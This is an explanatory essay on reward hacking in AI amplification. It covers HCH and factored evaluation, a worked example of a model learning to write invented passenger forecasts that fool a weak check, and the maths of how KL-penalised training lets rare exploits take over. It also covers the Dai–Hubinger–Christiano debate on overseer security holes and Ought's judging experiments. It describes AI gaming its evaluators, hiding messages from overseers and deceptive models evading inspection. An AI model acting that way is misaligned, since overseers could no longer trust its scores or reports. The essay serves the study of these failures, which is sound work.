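# Reward hacking in amplification: can models, and the people working with them, learn to exploit their own evaluators?

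## What is amplification, and what would hacking it mean?

Amplification is a family of proposals for training AI systems on tasks that no single person can judge. A person works on a hard question with several copies of the current model, each of which handles a part of it, and the team's answer or verdict is then used to train the next model. The researcher Paul Christiano set out much of the idea in online essays around 2016, as a way to keep human judgement at the centre of training even after models know more than their judges. Reward hacking is a training failure in which a model raises its score by exploiting errors in whatever does the scoring. It is relevant to amplification because copies of the model being trained help do the scoring.

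### Answers that nobody can grade

Training a model requires a signal of how well it is doing. A program can supply that signal for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for the label on a photograph. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these tasks or take in enough information to judge how well a machine does them.

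Waiting to see how things turn out helps less than one might hope. A city could learn which of two transit designs was better by building both, but each comparison would take about ten years. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano illustrated this trade-off with an email that an AI system writes for its user. The user can rate the email on sight, after the reply comes, or three years later, based on how the whole friendship has gone. Waiting longer makes the email easier to rate but gives the system more room to manipulate what the user looks at. Christiano thought that even a thousand human readers might not be enough to tell which of two drafts of an infrastructure bill is better.

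The usual workaround is to use a stand-in measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. Christiano and colleagues warned that a system trained hard on reported satisfaction might learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. They proposed amplification partly to avoid this problem, so the proposal is weaker if models can hack amplification too.

### One round of the loop

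Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for a system in which a person, H, works with several copies of a model, X. Given a question Q, H asks a copy of X a helpful subquestion, reads the answer, thinks of another subquestion, and after a fixed number of these exchanges writes an answer to Q. If Q is about which of two transit designs is better, H might ask which costs less, which serves more people and what could go wrong with each. H then weighs the replies against one another, which involves value judgements such as how much disruption a faster commute is worth. The hope is that X learns these judgements along with the facts.

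The next step is distillation, in which X trains on the pairs of questions and final answers until it can produce in one step roughly what the team produced in many. The improved X then replaces the old one, the team can handle somewhat harder questions, and the process repeats. At the start, X answers at random, so the team does no better than H alone, and X learns only the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then use those answers from X to build slightly better ones.

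H's time is expensive, so the 2018 design adds a second model, H′, which learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the replies. H′ then runs the team in H's place and generates most of the training data. H′ needs far fewer examples than X because it learns only to split questions and combine the replies. But H′ also picks up H's habits, good or bad, and repeats them many thousands of times.

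Amplification needs only a small gain from teamwork. If ten copies of X do 10 per cent better together than one copy does alone, X can still learn from them, however inefficient the arrangement. The final model need not keep this structure, and may solve a problem in one pass, in a way that looks nothing like how H divided it up.

### The idealised limit

If the loop ran forever and every copy were perfect, it would arrive at HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In the essay *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018; first published in January 2016), Christiano imagined a person called Hugh with a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

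*Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up reasoning, illustrates the scale with an example. You have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate to 100 very fast copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes of its own. If each copy has 100 assistants, and each of those has 100 more, the three layers contain just over a million assistants and provide about 250,000 hours of thought. No one involved spends more than 15 minutes or sees more than a fragment of the problem.

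*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, where the model already answers just as a person with access to that model would, so another round changes nothing. Reaching it would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time. This limit is attractive for safety because it contains only people. If they are careful and well-meaning, there is some reason to trust what they produce together.

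A reader of Christiano's essay objected that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh always passes on a certain kind of question and repeats whatever answer comes back, then every possible answer satisfies the definition, including a harmful one. Training that starts with simple questions, which Hugh answers alone, should rule out much of this. It would not help with questions that get passed along without anyone ever working out the answer. The answers to those would depend on accidents of training and on the habits of the people in the tree.

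### Splitting the work and splitting the checking

Amplification rests on the hypothesis, which Ought called factored cognition, that people can break arbitrarily complex thinking into small pieces that each need little context, even if the whole becomes very slow. Christiano told Filan that this hypothesis acts as a rough upper bound. If you trace the training backwards, the hardest thing the model learned should break down into simpler and simpler tasks, down to ones a person can do unaided. Some knowledge can't be broken down this way. For example, you can't work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by dividing the question into smaller ones. Someone has to measure it, or read a page by someone who did, and a neural network absorbs many such facts from its training data.

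A group can divide up the work of producing an answer or the work of checking one. In factored generation, the participants divide up the task itself. If they are asked for all the nouns in a sentence, they return a list. In factored evaluation, they divide up the judging and decide which of two proposed lists is better. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains why the organisation moved its experiments from generation to evaluation that year. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. And if a capable system already produces good answers, there is little point in rebuilding them from smaller pieces of work.

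Ought's other reason is that a learner that can't copy examples of good work exactly needs to know which shortfalls matter. Generation provides only the examples, while evaluation provides this information by ranking any answer against any other. The ranking defines a reward, which a model can raise honestly or by reward hacking. Factored evaluation also limits what each judge can see. In one experiment by Ought (2020), judges rated single steps of an argument without seeing the rest.

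### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five small algorithmic problems. One was to find where an item ends up after many repetitions of a permutation, a fixed shuffling of 64 items. The others were to find the distance between two points in a network, the value of a variable after a chain of assignments, the label attached to a cluster of connected points, and the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern.

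A short hand-written program replaced H. To find where an item lands after 37 shuffles, the program queried X for the item's position after 18, queried X again for where an item in that position lands after 18 more, then looked up the last shuffle itself. During training, X was never given the correct answers to the full problem. It was trained by supervised learning, which here means predicting the team's answer to each question, and the program had assembled those answers from X's own earlier replies.

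X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained directly on the true answers, and with roughly twice the computation per question. Ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas the loop called the hand-written program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. This was significant because it was not obvious that a model could learn from targets built from its own output without its answers degrading into nonsense.

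But the design could not have shown a model exploiting its overseer. X learned by copying answers, so it had no score to push up. Christiano and colleagues listed this among their simplifications, and suspected that many important applications would learn a reward from the composite system instead. The overseer was a fixed program, so it could not be swayed by confident prose or get tired. Its basic facts came from the problem itself and were always right. In the network task, when X named the next point on a route, the program also checked whether a link to that point existed, and returned a question mark if it did not.

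The experiments did have known correct answers, which a test for reward hacking needs because without them nobody can see when score and quality diverge. But they put no pressure on X to find the overseer's mistakes, and the overseer had no mistakes worth finding. The experiments are good evidence that the loop can run stably with no outside objective, but they are not evidence either way about exploitation.

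### What counts as hacking

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the true quality of an answer y, T(y), from the score the evaluator gives it, S(y). True quality means how well the answer serves what the developers want. Training can only use S. The score is misspecified if it ranks some answers differently from T, which in practice it nearly always does. Reward hacking happens when training shifts a model towards answers with higher S but lower T. The term also covers the milder case in which S rises and T stays the same.

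Hacking requires systematic errors in the evaluator, which a model can exploit repeatedly. Training tends to average out random errors. Hacking doesn't require anything like intent, because if answers of a certain kind score well, training makes them more frequent, whether or not the model represents the fact that it has an evaluator.

The typical sign of hacking is a widening gap between the evaluator's scores and the model's true performance. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team including Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a model on mathematics problems and had another language model judge its solutions. The judge's scores kept rising, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The team could see this only because it had the correct answers in reserve, and such answers aren't available for the tasks amplification is meant for.

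The same thing could happen when a team does the judging. Suppose a model writes reports that compare transit designs, and H scores each report with the help of four copies of the model. One copy checks the costs, another the passenger forecast, another the construction risks, and the last the effects on neighbourhoods. Each gives up to ten points, and H adds them up. Three copies work carefully, but the one checking the forecast looks only for a named method, a neat table and a margin of error, and never redoes the calculation.

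| Part of the report | Score before training | True quality before | Score after training | True quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Passenger forecast | 6 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Construction risks | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Effects on neighbourhoods | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 30 | 23 |

The model learns which check is weak from the total scores alone, without being told. Over thousands of reports, those with a properly calculated forecast score no higher than those with a polished but invented one, which takes less work. Training therefore favours invented forecasts, and the model puts the saved effort into the other three parts, where effort still raises the score.

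Much of the report really has improved, which is part of why the problem is hard to spot. Anyone who samples the costs section will be impressed. The total for true quality fell by only one point, but that understates the damage because the recommendation depends on the forecast, and an accurate cost estimate is of little use if few people will ride the line.

### Three claims to keep apart

The obvious response is to fix this overseer's one bad check, perhaps by having H ask a fifth copy to audit the forecast check. Whether that would work depends on why the check was bad. To answer that, it helps to separate three claims that discussions of amplification tend to conflate.

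One possibility is that the model will exploit its overseer. This can happen without amplification, since the forecast trick would work just as well if four hurried civil servants did the checking. To test for it, an experimenter trains a model on the verdicts of an overseer that splits up its work, then checks whether those verdicts diverge from a better measure of quality that was kept out of training.

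A more specific claim is that the overseer is exploitable because it contains the model. Suppose X has never learned that a fare rise drives passengers away. The copy that writes the forecast will leave this out, the copy that checks the forecast will not notice the omission, and a fifth copy brought in as auditor will approve it too. The gap carries over to the next round, because the X that has just learned to write hollow forecasts also helps judge them. Wang and colleagues describe a general tendency of this kind, in which models and their evaluators adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

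There is also a serious case for using copies of X as checkers, because they know what X knows, which may be exactly what it takes to catch a misleading report, and no outside checker may know as much. Christiano and colleagues also see an advantage over human organisations, because each copy trains only to solve the problem in front of it, so H has no office politics or conflicting loyalties to manage. Much depends on whether that stays true when the same training also rewards X for getting its reports past the check. A fair test would compare a checker that shares the writer's origins with an equally skilled one that does not. The question matters in practice well beyond amplification in the strict sense, because Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current AI systems to supply the reward for training their successors.

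The remaining claim is that the people come to mislead themselves. After many rounds of polished forecasts with high marks, H may stop asking how anyone calculated the numbers, and H′ then learns from H not to ask. Hubinger hopes that in the ideal tree all the optimisation comes from the people's own deliberate choices and none from "memetic selection", in which ideas win out because they pass easily from one person to the next, whether or not they are true. Hubinger accepts that the people might also follow a bad policy by accident or on purpose. None of this requires a reward. It could happen in a system that only copies what people do, and an experiment that tracks only the model's score would miss it. To find it, someone would have to track what the people ask, and what they accept without question, from one round to the next.

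## Why does rewarding answers invite exploitation when copying them may not?

A person and several copies of a model, working as a team, can train the next model either by writing answers for it to copy or by scoring the answers it writes. Hubinger calls the first imitative amplification and the second approval-based amplification. Christiano and colleagues tested only copying in 2018. When Ought moved to factored evaluation the following year, some researchers saw this as a step towards scoring and began to argue about whether a model trained on scores would learn to exploit the team scoring it.

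### Two objectives

Write Q for a question, y for an answer, and p(y | Q) for the probability that the model X gives that answer to that question. Both methods adjust X to make an average as large as possible, but they average different things:

- Imitation: log p(y | Q), averaged over the answers y that the team writes.
- Reinforcement learning: the team's score S(y), averaged over the answers y that X writes.

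The logarithm means that imitation penalises X heavily for treating the team's actual answer as very unlikely. For reward hacking, though, it matters most who writes the answers. Suppose the team would give full marks to some piece of confident nonsense. If nobody on the team ever writes it, imitation doesn't push X towards it. The team's weakness for this kind of nonsense has no effect, because the team doesn't judge anything.

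Under reinforcement learning, X writes the answers, with some randomness. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William Saunders, posting as William_S, 2019) gives a standard version of the update, in which each step samples an answer from the model, scores it, and makes it more probable in proportion to the score. If X ever produces the nonsense, the update makes it more probable, so X samples it more often and it is reinforced again. The score is the update's only measure of quality, so a high score that the team gave by mistake has the same effect as any other. In effect, training searches the answers X can produce for those the team scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

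Imitation still passes on the team's errors. If the team makes a certain mistake in 2 per cent of its answers, X should learn to make it about 2 per cent of the time. But reinforcement learning can turn a very rare answer into the usual one.

The two methods also converge to different limits. Perfect imitation leads to HCH, a tree that contains only people. Hubinger points out that the approval-based version leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, each maximising the approval of the part of the tree below it. That tree is much harder to reason about, and it directly rewards a model for fooling the person. One could recover HCH by having the person write an answer first and then score the model's answer by how close it comes. Hubinger doubted in a separate discussion that this would work, because the person still sees the model's answer before scoring it and may change their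 mind about what counts as close.

The approval-based version is attractive because a model trained for approval could offer arguments nobody on the team would have thought of. It could also offer ideas that seem compelling but turn out to be empty. If that took years to become clear, the method would look better than it was until then.

### How a one-in-a-thousand answer takes over

Developers often try to contain this search by penalising drift. They start from an existing model, usually one that has already learned by imitation, and subtract something from its score as its answers become less like the original's. The objective becomes

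average score − β × drift

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability ÷ old probability) over the answers the new model gives. An answer that the model now gives ten times as often as before contributes log 10, or about 2.3.

The best possible trade-off between score and drift has an exact form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) sets out:

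new share = old share × exp(score/β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the new shares add up to one. At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the objective, so score − β × log(new share ÷ old share) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging that gives the formula. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula holds whether the scores come from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness. It would also hold for scores from an amplified overseer.

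Suppose a model gives right answers 50 per cent of the time, and the overseer scores these 0.8. Another 49.9 per cent of its answers are wrong in ordinary ways and score 0.3. The remaining 0.1 per cent happen to exploit a flaw in the overseer and score 1.0. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the share of right answers by exp(8), or about 2,981, wrong answers by exp(3), or about 20, and exploits by exp(10), or about 22,026. The resulting relative weights are roughly 1,490, 10 and 22, so exploits make up 22 parts in 1,523, or 1.4 per cent. The table shows what happens as the penalty gets weaker.

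| | Before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers (score 0.8) | 50% | 97.9% | 90.2% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers (score 0.3) | 49.9% | 0.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Exploits (score 1.0) | 0.1% | 1.4% | 9.8% | 97.8% |
| Average score | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

With a strong penalty, training is almost entirely beneficial because it removes the ordinary wrong answers. As the penalty weakens, the average score keeps rising while the right answers disappear, so someone who watched only the score would see steady progress. When β falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the exploits become about seven times as common, but the average score barely changes.

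The switch happens so sharply because drift is penalized. Turning a one-in-a-thousand answer into a near certainty requires about log 1,000, or 6.9, units of drift. At β = 0.05, the penalty for that drift is 0.35, which is more than the extra 0.2 in reward that an exploit gets over a right answer. The penalty falls to 0.14 at β = 0.02, so the exploit then scores higher overall.

Halving the penalty β roughly cancels out the benefit of making exploits a thousand times rarer. In this example, exploits overtake right answers when β falls to about 0.032. If they were a thousand times rarer to begin with, they would overtake at about 0.015. The formula describes the end point of a search that misses nothing, but real training is less thorough, and a model can't be rewarded for an exploit it never samples. This gives some protection against an exploit that comes up once in a trillion answers, but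 very little against one that comes up once in a thousand.

### The drift penalty in practice

Experiments on this penalty have mostly used a single evaluator, with no amplified team behind it. In one of them, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a Llama model with eight billion parameters that trained on the verdicts of a judge that did no reasoning before it scored. The experimenters tried penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 and checked the results with a stronger judge. The model hacked the training judge to a similar degree at every weight. (These weights don't correspond to the values of β in the table, since the effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the scores.)

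Part of the problem is that the penalty applies equally to good and bad changes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a stronger penalty kept a small summarising model closer to where it started but reduced exploration. The penalty limits how far the model moves but does not control the direction. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) also reaches this conclusion mathematically, for a fixed automatic checker. Staying close to the starting model helps only if that model was good. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already making hacks rarer, and a stronger penalty undid that improvement and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821.

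The kind of error in the scores also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared light-tailed errors, where huge overestimates are extremely rare, with heavy-tailed ones, where they are merely uncommon. Loosening the penalty can make answers more and more useful if the errors are light-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any score without becoming more useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, which is encouraging. But their good case assumes that there are always better answers to find, whereas the scores in the table above stop at 1.0 and an exploit already gets the top score.

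Some developers now omit the drift penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples. It would therefore be unwise to assume that a drift penalty will make up for a flawed overseer in amplification.

### Dai's worry about security holes

In a comment on Saunders's post, Wei Dai, a regular contributor to online discussions of AI alignment, asked whether a long enough training run wouldn't eventually sample an answer that exploits a weakness in the amplified overseer, if it has any, and keep rewarding that answer until the model gives it nearly every time. Saunders agreed, and thought imitation had the same problem. He hoped the overseer might spend more computation on each new answer as the number of answers grew, so that it never accepted a bad one, or might reject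 many plausible answers to be safe. He said that neither idea was worked out.

Dai returned to the question after Ought moved to factored evaluation, this time with Hubinger and Christiano. DeepMind's research agenda on reward modelling had already described reward gaming as possibly the approach's greatest weakness, but cited video games and simulated robots where systems learned from an imperfect reward without gaming it. Dai suspected that those systems hadn't had enough computation to find exploitable flaws in the reward.

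Hubinger replied that an amplified version of an earlier model could inspect its successors. Suppose an attack on the overseer takes at least ten training steps to develop. Before the tenth step, the person and several copies of the last trusted model check every version trained after that model for signs of an attack. If they find one, they go back to the version before it appeared and retrain from there. If they can't tell whether a version is acceptable, they can train it to be more transparent. Many natural attacks also depend on the model knowing something the overseer doesn't. Hubinger thought those would fail, since an amplified overseer should know everything the model knows.

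He granted that all this depends on the overseer not being too easy to exploit. He also expected the training process to be much dumber than the model, so the worrying attacks would come from the model's own scheming.

Dai was not persuaded, because ruling out attacks that rely on hidden knowledge leaves all the others. A strong case for safety would have to list every kind of attack and show how the overseer catches it. The training process may be dumb, but it can use far more computation than the model does, so it can search harder and would eventually find every hole, if slowly. The overseer isn't very smart in the early rounds either. Amplification is also supposed to keep pace with progress in machine learning, which could well include smarter training methods.

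Dai pointed out in another discussion that exploitation doesn't require anyone to scheme, which may be the most important point. A model may be thinking about something unrelated to attacking the overseer, but in a way that triggers a flaw in the scoring, because training rewarded it for thinking that way. For example, an inspector examining the model that wrote hollow passenger forecasts for a new transit line would find it laying out a neat table, not plotting against the overseer.

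Hubinger answered that training changes a model slowly and smoothly, so some earlier version's amplified form should always be able to oversee the current one. Dai wasn't sure this would last, since people sometimes see where a line of improvement is heading and jump straight there, and future training methods might do the same. Hubinger accepted that what the inspectors would do was still very much an open question.

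Hubinger and Dai turned out to have been discussing different designs. Hubinger meant a model that learns its answers by copying, with inspection as a separate check. Dai thought that case was much easier, because only the inspection could go wrong in this way. But he understood Christiano and Ought to be planning reinforcement learning for the answers as well, which would let the model exploit any flaw in how the team scores them. Hubinger mostly agreed, and was warier than Christiano of giving up copying. Dai's objection still holds for the harder case, because although inspection can catch an obvious attack, an answer that exploits a blind spot may look fine to an inspector who shares it.

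### Knowing what the model knows

Hubinger's reply relies on informed oversight, which means that the overseer can work out everything the model knows about how good its answer is. An overseer can be smarter than the model and still be unable to do this. *Informed oversight*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of a Sudoku. The model solves the puzzle but hands over only some of the squares. The overseer wants to reward squares that belong to a complete solution, and it could solve the puzzle itself. But if the puzzle has many solutions, the overseer will probably find a different one, which doesn't help it judge the model's squares.

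In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats with no secret messages hidden in them. It can't detect such messages, so it has to give all the pictures the same score, and a model that hides messages does as well as one that doesn't. A commenter on the entry pointed out that this differs from the Sudoku case, where the model can prove that its squares are good by showing the rest of its solution, and a reward could encourage it to do that. Revealing a hidden message proves that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. The overseer therefore needs the model to supply evidence against its own work, and it is much less obvious how to reward that.

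Dai suggested that the overseer could give a low score to anything it doesn't understand. Christiano replied that this would sacrifice too much performance, because some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a model may have learned them from experience. An overseer that rejected them all would produce a weaker system than a less careful developer would. The alternative is to let the overseer look at the model's thinking as well as its answer, which requires some understanding of how the model works inside. In the transit case, this might show that the model never did the calculation behind its forecast, which couldn't be seen from the score.

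Trainers also have to decide how to use what the overseer sees. They can penalize a model for being hard to read, but a large enough gain in approval can outweigh the penalty. Or they can make transparency a constraint and reject any model that fails the inspection, however well it scores. Dai thought a constraint would do little about flaws in how answers are scored, but Hubinger thought it would help somewhat. The team might like a high-scoring model's answers because the model is tricking it, and it can rule that out if it can separately confirm that the model is hiding nothing.

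Even so, Hubinger did not favour the constraint. He expected transparency to be so hard to achieve that training would need to push towards it steadily, which a penalty does but a pass/fail constraint doesn't. He also thought a model with its own goals might game the inspection even if training didn't encourage it to. In the 2020 overview, he says that a steady push may teach the model to satisfy the inspection without being transparent. Occasional inspections that the model doesn't train on avoid that risk but may come too late, after a deceptive model has started to hide its deception.

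### Copying doesn't remove the search

Copying looks safer because scoring can go wrong in so many ways, and Dai leaned towards it. Christiano mentioned some ways to limit reinforcement learning, such as keeping the model near its original behaviour with something like a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better answers instead of taking the very best. He thought such limits might help but would be tricky, and that someone would have to fix the overseer's security holes anyway. A good way to act well is to consider many possible actions and take the one that scores highest. A system that can't do this while people are using it will lose out to one that can. Amplification itself also optimises, because it amplifies the optimising that each person in the team does.

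The numbers from the earlier example show how this could happen. Suppose a model that has only copied produces an exploit once in a thousand answers. A person asks it for ten answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. An exploit wins whenever one turns up among the ten, which is about 1 per cent of the time. The next model copies the winning answers, so it produces exploits at that rate. If the person again keeps the best of ten, the rate rises to 9.5 per cent, and after a third round it is 63 per cent. Each model has only copied the team's answers, but the final rate is the same as if the person had picked the best of a thousand answers from the first model.

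Saunders made a more general version of this argument. If a person in the team can search every possible answer for the one the overseer rates highest, then a model that copies this person would, given unlimited computation, reach the same result as reinforcement learning. Dai and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that this was hardly imitation, because if the team searches only a little for safety, a model that copies the team should do the same. Saunders answered that the larger search remains available unless someone forbids it. Forbidding it might make the system less capable, and nobody had yet worked out what a safe, limited search would look like.

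Dai's reply to Christiano seems right, though limited. A search run by the overseer is likely to be safer than one run by the training process, because the overseer knows about the case at hand. It can decide how many candidates to look at and avoid kinds that might trigger a flaw in the scoring. In the example, the person could stop at one round of ten, or take a second look at any answer that scored oddly well. With reinforcement learning, the designers have to choose safeguards in advance and apply them to every case. This gives imitation an advantage, but it shrinks as the team searches harder to stay competitive. Christiano put most of his hope in security amplification, which would combine copies of a model into a team much harder to fool than any single copy.

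In a later defence of imitation, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including one by Christiano and one by Hubinger and colleagues, and conclude that all six are flawed. Because their conclusion is about extinction and copying people, it does not settle whether imitation prevents exploitation in amplification. There the model copies a team made up partly of its own earlier versions, and it could pick up the team's exploits without endangering anyone's life.

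### When the model can't copy well enough

Christiano also objected that imitation can go badly even when the example is good. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from his blog on AI control, describes a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95 per cent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock them over in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

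By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The person never stacks blocks slowly, so a slow success matches nothing the person does, while a failure matches what the person does 5 per cent of the time. Failing every time therefore makes the robot hardest to tell apart from the person and most likely to do the same thing as the person. But the person wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly rather than fail.

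Amplification makes this problem hard to avoid, because the team is supposed to be better than the model. After enough rounds, the team will write answers that a single copy of the model cannot reproduce in one step. For a transit report, for example, the team may do a long calculation and put the results in a table. A model that can't do the calculation can still imitate the table, and will produce a forecast with no calculation behind it even though no one rewarded it for doing so. Dai suggested that the team could write at the model's level, as a teacher does with a child, making its answers harder until the model stops learning well and then easing off. That might work, but the team would have to notice when the model was learning only what an answer looks like.

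Christiano's response was to fall back on maximisation, for example by having a rater score how well the robot's actions reproduce what the person meant to do. A rater can give a slow success a high mark and a skilful imitation of failure a low one. Ought had preferred evaluation partly for the same reason. But training then again maximises the rater's marks, so they have to be accurate even for answers that nobody on the team would have written.

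## How can every step pass inspection while the whole answer is wrong?

The overseer of the transit report failed because one of its four checks was careless. But an overseer that splits up its work can also fail when every check is careful, if the mistake doesn't lie inside any one part.

### Errors between the parts

Suppose the passenger forecast for a new line assumes a train every four minutes, while the cost estimate assumes one every ten. Each section is correct under its own assumption, so two careful checkers, who each see only one section, pass them both. The city then approves a line whose estimated cost is too low for the service the forecast assumes.

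An error can also be spread over many steps, so that it is too small to notice in any one of them. Suppose the forecast comes from multiplying twenty figures together, such as the share of residents who work in the centre and the share of those who would give up driving. If each figure is 3 per cent too high, a checker who sees only one of them will probably let it pass. But 1.03 to the power of twenty is about 1.81, so the forecast is about 81 per cent too high.

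H could ask more copies of the model to compare the parts with each other. Four parts make only six pairs, but a hundred make 4,950, and some contradictions only appear when three or more parts are compared together. Training on the team's scores can also reinforce contradictions that these checks miss, for example by favouring reports that assume frequent trains in the forecast but not in the budget.

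### Judging a review without reading it

Ought's first experiments on factored evaluation used people in every role. A judge had to say what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, much less than a full review. Two experts who had read the whole review each gave an answer, one honest and the other wrong but meant to sound plausible. The experts could argue as they liked, but were not allowed to misquote the review.

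The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts replied to each question, and a new judge, who faced the same limits, decided which reply was honest. That judge could also ask questions, which were handled the same way, until a judge felt able to choose without asking any.

By October 2019 Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. It had hoped that players would discover good lines of questioning by trying to win, but many of their strategies suited only this game and these reviews. Judges also made simple mistakes, such as misreading a question, and one mistake could let the malicious expert win. The trees of questions grew very large. In the most extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions, and after more than two months they had no answer to the original question.

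The trees were too large, so Ought had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest. This saves a lot of work, but it helps the honest expert only if that expert knows which branch contains the other's mistake.

### Forty-nine arguments about films

For its next experiment, in 2020, Ought had experts write out the whole argument in advance. One expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of relations between men and women. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

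Each judge saw one step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true, so they did check how the parts fitted together. Ought analysed 49 of these trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, using 2,722 judgements. That total includes judgements on two simpler versions of each tree, one with no evidence and one with quotes but no subclaims.

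At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their judgements by picking a percentile, such as the 25th, and failing the step if the judgement at that percentile was below a threshold. If any step failed, the whole tree failed, and the claim counted as false.

The judges could do no better than guess without evidence, and their results with the full trees depended heavily on the rule. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that were accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right.

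| A step fails if | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 1st percentile is below 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| the 1st percentile is below 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| the 25th percentile is below 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| the median is below 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The high precision in the top row is partly a result of how Ought chose the settings. After seeing the data, Ought looked for the rule that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 0.8. The rule accepted only 11 claims, of which 10 were true, and accepting one more false claim would have cut precision to 0.83. Rejecting every claim unread would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

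The rule in the top row uses the 1st percentile, which is nearly the lowest judgement anyone gave. The average tree had about 32 judgements, and one sceptic could get it rejected. This rule rejected almost all the false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. Less extreme rules accepted many false claims, because the judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. Most steps got an average above 50 per cent, even those that supported false claims.

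The full trees also did little better than the simpler version with quotes and no subclaims, which reached a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 0.65 with its own best settings. Ought did not think its data could show a real difference between the two. The results give some evidence that people can judge a claim from fragments of a text they haven't read, but none yet that splitting the argument into subclaims helps them.

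### Why false claims got through

Ought examined nine false claims that passed when the rule used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. In eight, judges had failed to notice that evidence was missing for part of the claim. Eight of the nine also had steps too complicated to judge well.

One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the whole world even though China had banned the film. It had four subclaims:

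- The review stressed the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- It stressed the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- It described the politically charged reception.
- The reviewer was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban.

These seem to add up to the main claim, but they don't establish that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the *political statement*. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges could see the main claim and everything offered to support it, but still missed the gap. The second expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotes, and quoting a review can't show that something is missing from it.

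Another case depended on missing context. The false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats". Remarks scattered through the review showed that they were older and that one was a college graduate. Ought describes the pattern as a claim that looks more than 60 per cent likely given the quote, but less than 10 per cent likely given the whole text. A review might run to 5,000 characters, and the second expert had about 200 to correct the impression.

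The same problem affected true claims. A reviewer can make it obvious that a film is good by describing scene after scene sympathetically, without ever saying so. An expert who has to prove the point with short quotes may then have nothing suitable to quote.

These results don't measure reward hacking. The experts were Ought staff who chose claims suited to small trees, and nobody trained them, or any model, to find the judges' blind spots. A model trained against thousands of such judges would presumably get more false claims past them. To fix the problems it found, Ought proposed letting rebuttals include claims of their own and breaking complicated steps into simpler ones. Simpler steps are easier to judge, but an argument then needs more of them.

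### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports a problem with long arguments, found in tests of debate, a method in which two debaters defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. People played all the roles, and the questions were about physics. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

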